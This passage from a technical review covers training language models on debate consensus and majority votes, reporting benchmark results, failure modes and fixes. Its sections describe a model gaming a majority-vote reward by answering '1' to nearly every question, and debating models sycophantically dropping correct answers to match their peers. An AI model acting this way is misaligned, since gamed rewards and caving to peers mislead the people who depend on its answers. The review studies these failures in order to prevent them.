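A debate ends when all copies agree, or after five rounds with a vote. The model then trains with GRPO. The reward for a fresh answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = 2\,[\,y = y^{*}\,] + 0.5\,\text{format}(y) + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the debate's answer $y^{*}$ and 0 if not. The format term is 1 if the text follows the required layout, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A correctly laid-out answer of 120 tokens gets a reward of 2.68 if it matches the debate's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't, while cutting an answer from 360 tokens to 120 adds only 0.16. Agreement with the debate therefore affects the reward most when only some of the fresh answers match. When they all match, as on an easy question, their rewards differ only because of layout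 and length, and GRPO in its usual form scales up those differences.

After one round of training, all six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, improved on GSM-Plus, by an average of 8.92 points. This gain put the single trained model 2.38 points above a debate among three copies, which is better than the result Subramaniam and colleagues got with one model answering alone.

Other tests were less favourable. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in its training text that hurt it on easier questions. The pressure to be brief might also have hurt it on these questions. Llama 3B, trained on GSM-Plus, lost 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the smallest Qwen model lost 2.3 points on common-sense questions. The larger models mostly improved on subjects they had not trained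 on. Llama 8B, for example, gained 7.8 points on ARC-Challenge after training on GSM-Plus.

The average of 8.92 also overstates the typical gain. Srivastava and colleagues trained each model in six ways, combining two sampling temperatures with three lengths of training, and the scores in their main table mostly match the best of the six on the test questions. Averaged over all six settings in the appendix, the gain on GSM-Plus is about 4.9 points. Some runs failed almost completely. On GSM8K, Llama 3B ended at 2.7% in one run, and Llama 8B ended at 0.15% in another, down from 81.7% before training. Someone without an answer key would have had trouble choosing the best setting, although failures this severe would be obvious.

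A second round of debate and training brought little benefit. Models above 7 billion parameters ended on average 0.92 points below their earlier best, and smaller ones 1.6 points below. The smallest Qwen model lost 0.9 points on GSM8K. The main text reports that it lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus, but the appendix shows a 5.8-point drop, from 55.9% after the first round to a best second-round score of 50.1%.

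Srivastava and colleagues link these losses to sampling temperature. They measured how much the second round changed the smallest Qwen model's probabilities. The KL divergence from the previous version was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at 0, and the model forgot less when its probabilities changed less. They now start small models at 0.7 and lower the temperature to 0.3 in later rounds. The pattern makes sense, since a model that samples more unusual answers can also be rewarded for them. But a low temperature doesn't always prevent the losses. Llama 8B fell to 0.15% at a temperature of 0.2, while the equally long run at 0.8 ended at 85.2%.

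### Learning from the answers that lost

The method of Samanta and colleagues, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment or MACA, makes more use of the minority. Three copies of a model each answer twice, before and after reading the others' solutions, and the vote on the second answers supplies the pairs for DPO. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

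Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred solution, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. The prompt $x$ contains the question and the other copies' first solutions, so the model also learns how to respond to them.

In these experiments, DPO steeply lowered the probability of rejected solutions, while the probability of preferred solutions stayed level or rose slightly. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the training mainly discourages minority answers. In the debate about the car, it would discourage the solution that reached 300 miles.

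Even so, most scores rose. The table shows accuracy on MATH before and after training with DPO.

| Model | Alone, before | Alone, after | In debate, before | In debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 7.7% | 23.5% | 32.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3B | 27.9% | 40.7% | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| Phi 4B | 34.6% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 8B | 22.9% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 59.7% |

Phi hardly changed on MATH, but it gained almost ten points on GSM8K when answering alone. Each of two further rounds of debate and training typically added one to three points.

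Training also changed how models responded to other copies' solutions during debate. Before training, only Qwen clearly benefited from reading them. The average Llama 3B copy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3% on its first answer to 49.2% on its second, and the average Llama 8B copy's accuracy stayed about the same. After one round of training, the average Llama 8B copy improved from 44.5% to 55.7% on MATH during the debate. It had evidently learned to give good solutions more weight than bad ones, whereas Choi and colleagues' argument that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged assumes that copies weight them equally. Including the other copies' solutions in the training prompt raised the average accuracy of second answers in seven of eight comparisons.

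The two studies' results conflict on which training method works best. Samanta and colleagues got their best results from DPO and KTO with three of the four models, and GRPO came first only with Phi, on some tests. Srivastava and colleagues got better results from GRPO with all three models they compared. Their smallest model scored 55.9% on GSM-Plus with GRPO and 51.3% with DPO.

One possible reason is that GRPO can use the label from a unanimous debate to score fresh answers, whereas DPO has to skip such debates. When Srivastava and colleagues left out the questions on which all copies agreed immediately, the smallest model reached only 51.6%, although leaving them out also made the training set smaller. In both studies, imitating the winning solutions was the weakest option. In the MACA experiments, imitation lowered Llama 8B's score on GSM8K from 57.9% to 42.1%.

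### How much of the gain is finishing the answer

To save computing power, Samanta and colleagues cut off every answer after 256 tokens. They also required the final answer in a fixed format, so a model that wrote "The answer is A" got no credit. These rules made some starting scores very low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, untrained Qwen scored 0.5% and untrained Llama 3B scored 0.7%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

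After training on mathematics, the two models scored about 17% and 11% on GPQA. Both scores are below chance, though the researchers present them as strong generalisation to a new field. When the token limit was doubled, both trained models scored 23.7%, which is no better than guessing. The models had largely learned to give an answer at all. Llama 8B also scored lower on MATH than the smaller Llama, which again suggests that the token limit was lowering scores.

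In the most useful check, Samanta and colleagues took models trained on short debates and raised their output limit to 2,048 tokens, which was enough for every answer to finish.

| Model and test | 256 tokens, before and after | 2,048 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% |
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% |
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% |

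With a higher token limit, most of the gain from training remained on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice test of quantitative reasoning, but the gain on MATH shrank from 15.2 points to 6.3. The higher limit alone raised the untrained model's MATH score by 27 points, nearly twice as much as training did under the lower limit. In a separate test with 512 tokens, Llama 3B's gain of 10.8 points on GSM8K disappeared.

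Samanta and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the gains came from finishing more answers within the length limit and how much came from better reasoning. They attributed at least 69% to reasoning in every case. For Qwen on MATH, they attributed nothing to finishing, even though about 83% of the untrained model's answers had hit the limit. That is hard to reconcile with the 27 points the untrained model gained from extra space. The test without a limit deserves more trust because it measures the effect directly.

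Qwen's score on common-sense questions rose from 3.8% to 63.4%, the largest gain in the study. However, a more lenient marking program that accepted answers in plain words showed that 38.2 of those 59.6 points came from putting the answer in the required format.

Without a limit on answer length, the trained models were still more accurate, and their answers were 22% to 36% shorter and so took less compute to produce. But a developer whose models already finish their answers should expect smaller gains than the headline figures.

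### What the debate adds to the label

If much of the benefit comes from finishing, the quality of the labels may not matter much. Samanta and colleagues repeated their training but sorted the debate solutions by true answers instead of votes, and the results were about the same. Llama 8B, trained with DPO and answering alone, scored 45.1% on MATH with true answers and 46.4% with votes. On GSM8K, it scored 76.3% with true answers and 77.7% with votes.

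They take this as evidence that a model's own consensus can replace an answer key. But both methods also favour solutions that finish, because one that breaks off before giving an answer can match neither the vote nor the key. If this is most of what the model learns, errors in the labels do little harm. Some of the differences in results also reflect unstable training more than the labels. Llama 3B, trained on true answers with KTO, fell from 27.9% to 12.5% on MATH, while the version trained on votes rose to 39.2%. True answers can't be worse information than a vote that is often wrong, so the run on true answers must have failed for some other reason.

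The labels made more difference in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which involves no debate. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those whose answers matched the consensus of other models. Its accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose by 8.5 points from 50.5%. This was about 81% of the gain from training with the true answers, so errors in the consensus reduced the gain by around two points. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 4.5 points on one test and lost slightly on two others.

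To test whether the discussion itself helps, Samanta and colleagues compared MACA with training on a vote taken before any copy had read another's answer. They used DPO for one version of this early-vote training and GRPO for another, which imitated TTRL, the best-known form of majority-vote reinforcement learning. MACA with DPO beat the early vote with DPO in all eight combinations of model and test. Llama 8B, for example, gained 17.1 points on MATH with MACA and 3.7 with the early vote. MACA also beat the TTRL-style training in six of the eight cases, and in the other two the difference was within the variation between runs.

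This is the best evidence so far that debate improves training data, because the comparison with DPO keeps the training method the same. It doesn't show why, since debate changes both the labels and the text. MACA trains on solutions that the copies wrote after seeing other attempts, so either change could explain the improvement. The other copies' solutions in the training prompt are probably not the reason, because leaving them out made little difference to how well a copy answered alone.

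### Agreement and variety after training

Training made the copies agree much more often. Before training, all three Qwen copies ended their debates on GSM8K questions with the same answer in 13.4% of cases. After training, they did so in 43.4%. Cases in which all three disagreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose less, from 49.6% to 58.5%.

Samanta and colleagues count this agreement as a success, but Subramaniam and colleagues would count it as a loss of diversity, because one of their measures is the share of copies whose final answer differs from the majority's. By this measure, their separate models stayed about as diverse over several rounds, while the repeatedly trained single model became much more uniform. When a question has one right answer, disagreement is hardly a goal in itself, since it means that at least one copy is wrong. A developer wants to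 preserve the variety of reasoning that lets one copy catch another's mistake.

Three other measures that Subramaniam and colleagues used look at the solutions themselves:

- They measured how far apart in meaning the solutions that reached the majority answer were.
- They tested how unlikely one critic found the other critics' solutions.
- They compared the probabilities that an outside model gave to the different copies' texts.

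Diversity was higher among the separately trained models than in the single-model version by all three measures. The first measure is the most relevant to reasoning because it compares solutions that reach the same answer. But all three have the usual weakness of mistaking new wording for new methods, and models that train on their own writing could easily develop different styles.

MACA raised Pass@20 on MATH by as much as 22.4 points. Pass@20 is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in 20 attempts. If training only made a model more certain of its usual answers, it would solve no new questions in 20 attempts, and it might lose some that it used to get right by luck. The increase is evidence against the idea that the model agreed with itself more simply because it had lost useful lines of reasoning.

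The token limit complicates this result too, because a model that finishes more of its answers has more chances to be right. Pass@$t$ doesn't measure how many different methods a model uses, so a model that solved every equation the same way could have a perfect score.

### Students of debating teachers

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two larger teachers debate and a smaller student learns from them without any vote. The student first writes its own answer to a task, and the teachers then discuss the task for two rounds. Given the transcript of this discussion, each teacher computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teachers', but the student never sees the transcript.

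The teachers do not have to agree. After the debate, each one states its confidence from 0 to 100, and the more confident teacher gets more weight. The effect is mild, since scores of 90 and 50 give weights of about 60% and 40%, and even scores of 100 and 0 give only 73% and 27%. A teacher in the minority therefore still influences the student, whereas a majority label would leave out its answer.

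In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used two teacher models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, to train a student with 4 billion. After training on the teachers' debates, the student averaged 48.1% on two programming tests, compared with 44.4% after training on the larger teacher alone and 42.0% after training on both teachers without a debate. On three tests of using software tools, it averaged 25.7% with debate, 23.3% with the larger teacher alone and 24.1% with both teachers but no debate. When the researchers left out the confidence weights, debate still helped with programming but not with tool use. A third round of debate lowered the scores on all five tests, which they attribute to the longer transcript.

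The student scored higher than its larger teacher on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, by 29.8% to 25.6%. This is less surprising given that the student had just trained on 30,000 programming problems and the researchers had used LiveCodeBench to choose which saved version of it to keep. The fairer comparison is with the student trained without debate, from the larger teacher alone, which scored 25.0% and was chosen in the same way.

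For programming, Wang and colleagues deliberately reduce variety. Suppose that the teachers give a 60% chance to a solution with a loop and a 40% chance to one in which a function calls itself. A student trained to match both may start one program and finish the other. The researchers therefore use reverse KL divergence, which strongly penalises text to which the teachers assign a low probability and so pushes the student towards the more probable solution. This gave the score of 48.1%, compared with 40.7% for the version that puts the most weight on covering every solution. The student could still find more solutions over repeated attempts. With the best of 16 attempts per problem, it scored 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 36.0% after learning from one teacher.

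Several other recent methods keep the debate but supplement or replace the vote with a stronger signal. *AgentArk* (2026) transfers the reasoning of several models to one, and works best with a separate model that scores each step. *Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model on both its first answers and its answers after reading a debate, with rewards from an answer key. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) studies models that look up documents before answering. It uses true answers to turn each debate into short records of which source to trust and which candidate answers to avoid, so that the model doesn't learn the language of debate. *MADA-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the generators and critics of Subramaniam and colleagues.

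### Small models and single right answers

Apart from GPT-3.5, the models trained in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 9 billion. Small models make many errors that a vote can remove, and they often fail to finish or format an answer. Stronger models have fewer of both problems, so they have less to gain. In the experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, the largest Qwen model improved by only 0.9 points on GSM8K, where it already scored 92.8%. A model can also be too weak to benefit. Under the 256-token limit, Qwen 2B solved none of the problems from a mathematics competition before or after training.

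The tasks also had answers that a program could check. Counting debate votes requires this in practice, because a program can count how many copies answered 300 but not how many paragraphs about speed limits express the same view. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method needs further study on open-ended tasks. If a developer sorted opinions into majority and minority and trained on them with DPO, the results from MACA suggest that the main effect would be to make the model less likely to express the minority opinion. Making minority answers less likely tends to raise accuracy on mathematics problems, where those answers are usually wrong, but on a contested question no such gain would offset the loss of the minority view.

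## What training does when the majority is wrong

Samanta and colleagues compared their debate method with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which has no debate. Zuo and colleagues introduced TTRL in 2025 to train models on questions that come without answers, often the same test questions that researchers then use to measure the result. Like other forms of majority-vote reinforcement learning, it repeats four steps:

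1. The model writes a group of independent answers to each question, often 32 or 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model, and the new version answers the questions again.

Training a model on its own majority vote can work very well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result from the original TTRL experiments on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were on average more accurate than its original majority vote, so it had learned more than to give its old majority answer on the first attempt.

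The labels come from the model being trained. If its most frequent answer is wrong, the model starts the next round more likely to give that answer.

### One question over several rounds

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and scatters the remaining 25% over other wrong answers. The vote picks the 45% answer. As a simple picture of training, each round multiplies the weight of the majority answer by $e$, about 2.72, and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. After one round, the wrong answer's share is

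$$\frac{0.45e}{0.45e+0.30+0.25}\approx 0.69$$

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (wrong) | 45% | 69% | 86% | 99.2% |
| Right answer | 30% | 17% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Other answers | 25% | 14% | 6% | 0.4% |

The factor $e$ comes from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty. Here the penalty strength is 1, and each round uses the latest model as the reference. If the reference were always the original model, the wrong answer would stay at 69%.

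Training treats the right answer like the scattered wrong ones, since none of them match the label. If the right answer had started at 45%, it would have risen to 86% in two rounds. A view the model expressed 30% of the time on a contested question would also fall to 8%.

### A model that answered "1" to everything

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems with a majority-vote reward. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2 for an answer that matched the vote and had the right format. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, almost every answer was "1". This is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems, so the model's accuracy was no better than it would have been if it had always answered "1".

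This is answer collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to almost every question. In the worked example, a wrong answer took over only one question. Ye and colleagues attribute the spread to the model using the same parameters for every question. When "1" wins the vote on a few questions, training makes "1" slightly more likely on every question, so it wins more votes.

A model trained on majority votes can keep reasoning correctly but give a wrong answer. Asked for the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes, one such model correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then wrote that the answer was 1. Ye and colleagues found that the probabilities of answer tokens moved away from the original model much faster than those of reasoning tokens. Changing a short answer incurs a smaller KL penalty than changing a whole solution, which is penalized at many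 tokens. Their penalty was also weak. At the strength they used, 0.005, the formula behind the worked example would multiply the majority answer's weight by $e^{200}$.

Once a model has collapsed, training keeps it there. GRPO learns nothing from unanimous answers and strongly penalizes a lone dissenting answer. Ye and colleagues prove that the collapsed state is stable in a simplified model of the final answer, but this does not mean that every run collapses.

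Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report another failure in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, a set of thirty hard competition problems. Almost all the majority labels were wrong throughout training. Accuracy started at only 0.8%, so it had little room to fall, and it dropped to zero. Meanwhile, the share of answers that agreed with the vote approached 100%, so the model became nearly certain of answers that were almost all wrong.

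### Why more samples do not help

A vote can go wrong in two ways. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may by chance favour an answer that is not the model's most common one. Wang and colleagues show that larger samples fix only the chance errors. For a yes-or-no question that the model gets right with probability $\rho$, a vote over $m$ answers differs from the model's true majority with a probability of at most

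$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

This limit shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. When the true majority is wrong, the label can be right only if the sample's majority differs from the true one by chance, and a larger sample makes that less likely. In the worked example, the right answer wins a vote of 16 about 24% of the time and a vote of 64 about 8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues increased the sample size from 16 to 64 for a mathematics model that already solved nearly half the problems, and both the labels and the training became steadier. Ye and colleagues compared sample sizes of 8 and 64 in a version of their own method. Each training step took five times as long with 64, but average accuracy stayed at 34.4%. They suspect that large samples strengthen false agreement. The unchanged accuracy fits a simpler explanation, that chance errors were not the main problem.

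### How wrong labels can cancel out

A model trained by TTRL can outperform its own original vote, which would be hard to explain if every wrong label acted as in the worked example. Wilson and colleagues explain this by the effect of batching. Training adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch and makes a single update to the shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

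The other questions can therefore outweigh a wrong label. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on majority labels still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those questions.

This works only if the errors do not share a direction. When a batch becomes four times as large, the sum of the useful parts of the changes becomes about four times as long because they point the same way, while the sum of unrelated errors becomes only about twice as long. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. If each reward flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one, so with 30% of rewards flipped, training still moves in the right direction at 40% of the strength. When the researchers instead flipped the same share by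 a rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

A model that drifts towards answering "1" makes the same error on many questions, so the errors add up. Errors can also accumulate when training repeats the same questions, as in the AIME25 run, which went through its thirty questions 240 times. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail in such cases, and where a model has learned a widespread misconception.

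The measurements describe individual updates, including some at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps. Over a full run, small differences build up, and the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. The worked example therefore exaggerates the danger of one wrong label in a large and varied batch, but it fairly describes what happens when nothing else in the batch corrects that label.

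### Which runs fail

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five models and scored each at the end, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems, and the last column covers the math questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | AIME25 | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
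| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3% → collapsed | 18.5% → 29.9% | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8% → collapsed | 22.0% → 33.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.4% → 3.3% | 34.3% → 44.8% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 8.0% → 15.2% | 46.8% → 53.7% | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1% → 17.4% | 43.1% → 52.7% | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

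On any one test, models with higher starting accuracy were less likely to collapse. But no single threshold for starting accuracy separates improvement from collapse on all the tests. Llama improved on AMC after starting at 18.5% and collapsed on MMLU-Pro after starting at 43.5%.

The answer format may be part of the reason. Wrong answers on AMC can scatter over many numbers, while wrong answers to multiple-choice questions fall on a few options. Every multiple-choice question also uses the same letters, so a preference for one letter can spread more easily.

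Training length is another likely reason. The settings that Wang and colleagues list work out to about 3,400 batches for MMLU-Pro, compared with about 400 for AMC and 600 for MATH-500. On GPQA, where the models trained for about 500 batches, accuracy changed by less than three points for every model. High starting accuracy may only delay the decline. In a longer run by Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

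A developer could stop training when accuracy peaks, but finding the peak requires some questions with known answers, because agreement keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. Total collapse is easy to spot without an answer key, since different questions all get the same answer. That sign is absent when a model grows more certain of a different plausible mistake on each question.

### Abstaining when the vote is split

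GRPO gives weak majorities extra force. If a share $f$ of the answers matches the label, each matching answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This is 0.58 when three quarters of the answers match and 1.73 when only a quarter do. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore accept a majority label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise they treat no answer as correct. They also penalise answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average while writing them.

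With this method, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 1.9% to 8.4% on AIME25, compared with 2.6% for TTRL. The gain depended on both rules. The score was 1.2% without the penalty for rare answers and 3.9% without abstention. AIME25 has only thirty problems, though, so the difference between 2.6% and 8.4% is less than two problems. The benefit was clearer on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 14.5% with TTRL before its accuracy declined, and 41.6% with abstention and penalties.

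Abstaining can also discard correct labels. Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% on Minerva with the new method, slightly below its 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model's answers varied widely, and that correct answers with different rounding or notation split the vote further, so the method often had no label to train on.

The rule would not help in the worked example, because a lead of 45% to 30% passes both tests. Wang and colleagues tried a method that makes smaller updates when the vote is split. It matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but two of those 24 were ties on AIME25 in which every method collapsed. Being cautious about split votes can't correct a clear majority that is wrong.

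### Checking answers with tools

A computer program can provide evidence beyond the vote itself. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra weight in the vote, usually five votes instead of one.

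This could make the correct answer win in the worked example. If the check passes half of the correct solutions, the 30 correct solutions out of 100 get 90 votes. The 45 solutions with the popular wrong answer get fewer than 90 votes as long as less than a quarter of them pass. A check can therefore miss many correct solutions and still help if it rarely approves wrong ones.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with TTRL on five models and three sets of mathematics problems, and the method did better in all fifteen cases. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under TTRL, but gained at most two points on the easier sets. Most of its AIME gain depended on having a separate coding model write the checks, since it scored only 16.7% when it wrote its own. Two other models did almost as well with their own checks as with the coding model's.

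The largest improvement came on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. The score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 52.1% to 48.6% with TTRL, but rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the answers. Such a puzzle has only four possible solutions, so having a reliable solver is almost the same as having the correct answers.

Poor checks can do harm. Using a coding model with 0.5 billion parameters for the checks made the labels less stable than a plain vote did. Discarding every solution that failed the check was also less reliable than giving more weight to those that passed, because the checks were often wrong. Giving the model being trained access to the tools, while still rewarding agreement, produced worse results than TTRL.

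### Buying a few true labels

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wrong labels cause the collapse. The researchers used an answer key to leave out every question whose majority label was wrong, and training remained stable. When they included those questions, label accuracy kept falling until the model's performance collapsed.

A developer without a full answer key could pay people to answer some of the questions. The researchers used true labels for 20% of the questions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

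| Model | Majority labels only | 20% true labels, chosen at random | 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding true labels for randomly chosen questions to the majority labels for the other questions made almost no difference. Models trained on the true labels alone did better than models trained on both, so the wrong majority labels were cancelling out the benefit of the true ones.

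A method called CARE uses two small classifiers that look at features such as the spread of the votes, the length of the answers and the model's internal activity. The first estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE keeps the majority labels that seem most reliable. For the remaining questions, the second estimates how much a true label would change the GRPO advantages. CARE obtains true labels for those with the largest expected change and drops the rest from training.

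Suppose four of eight answers share the same mistake and two are right. Correcting the label reverses the signs of these six advantages, and the distance between the old and new advantages is about 5.0. If none of the eight is right, the true label makes every advantage zero, and the distance is only 2.8. A true label therefore matters most when the right answer is present but outvoted, as in the worked example.

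CARE's advantage over random choice comes from both better purchases and the removal of doubtful majority labels. When the researchers used the answer key to choose purchases but kept all the other majority labels, the 8B model scored 39.5%, four points lower than with CARE.

### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, still rewards an answer according to how many other answers agree with it, but masks the tokens of the final answer, so the update acts only on the reasoning and the formatting. The model therefore can't earn more reward simply by learning to write "1" at the end.

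Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 67.3% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 68.3% when trained on true answers and 59.6% for the best version saved before the collapse under ordinary majority voting. Across nine tests, the method came within 0.7 points of training on true answers for all three models. It also includes extra votes from short comparisons between pairs of solutions, but the mask keeps it stable, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. Giving answer tokens a quarter of the normal update was safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. Scoring the reasoning with a separate reward model, without a mask, led to a collapse within 40 steps for all three reward models tested.

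Masking doesn't correct a wrong label. In the worked example, the 45% answer would still earn the most reward, and training would strengthen the reasoning that leads to it. Ye and colleagues argue that the model can recover from such errors. They followed 3,795 problems that the model had failed in all eight of its first attempts, and by the end it had solved about 65% of them at least once. This running total can only go up, though, and it includes lucky answers the model may not be able to repeat.

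They also tried the mask on open-ended writing, where the reward was the model's certainty about its final text instead of a vote. Without the mask, the model soon answered nearly every prompt with three dots. With the mask, its scores fell at first and then recovered, and a judge model rated its writing 4.04 on average, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked model just before it collapsed.

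## Sycophancy in debate transcripts and in models trained on them

A majority label can be wrong because most copies of a model independently made the same mistake. In a debate, it can also be wrong because a copy that had the right answer dropped it after reading the others' responses. Training on that transcript may teach the model to give in the same way.

### How often models give up a right answer

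In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two or three models debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They looked at debates that opened with a disagreement in which at least one model was right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that did not end with every model giving the right answer. On common-sense questions, it was 82% for two copies of Qwen3-32B and 86% for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. With three copies of each, it was 43% and 49%.

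Despite its name, this rate also counts debates in which the models still disagreed at the end. Two copies that never changed their answers would score 100%, so a high rate can come from models keeping their answers as well as from giving in. Adding a judge to the two Qwen copies halved the rate to 41%, but a judge has to pick an answer, so no debate could end unresolved. Choosing at random between the two opening answers would give 50%.

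Two other measures apply to individual models. The negative agreement rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The sycophancy score is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far a model's reply echoes the others instead of reasoning independently. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 across the debates on common-sense questions. Part of this correlation may come from the grader's instructions, which list changing an answer to match the others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy.

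Yao and colleagues also told the models how agreeable to be, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen copies were least accurate on common-sense questions when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. The largest difference in any pairing was 5.9 points.

The collapse rate also doesn't measure how accurate a vote would have been without the debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) took votes before and after two rounds of debate. They tested ten groups of three, each a different combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, it lowered the accuracy of seven, including a group of one Llama and two Mistral models that fell from 40% to 28%. On GSM8K, six groups improved.

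A model in these debates was most likely to drop a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers dropped, and in many cases increased it.

### Losses, recoveries and distraction

Wynn and colleagues found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, so a fair comparison needs rates rather than counts. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of a model over three rounds. For comparison, they had other copies revise their answers equally often without seeing anyone else's. They report a vulnerability rate, the chance that a copy with a right answer has a wrong one in the next round, and a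 recovery rate, the chance that a copy with a wrong answer corrects it.

| Model and test | Vulnerability | Recovery | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard arithmetic | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard arithmetic | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard arithmetic | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MMLU subjects | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
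| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU subjects | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU subjects | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens.

A recovery rate above the vulnerability rate does not guarantee progress. If a copy is right with probability $a$, and its vulnerability and recovery rates are $v$ and $r$, one round changes its expected accuracy by

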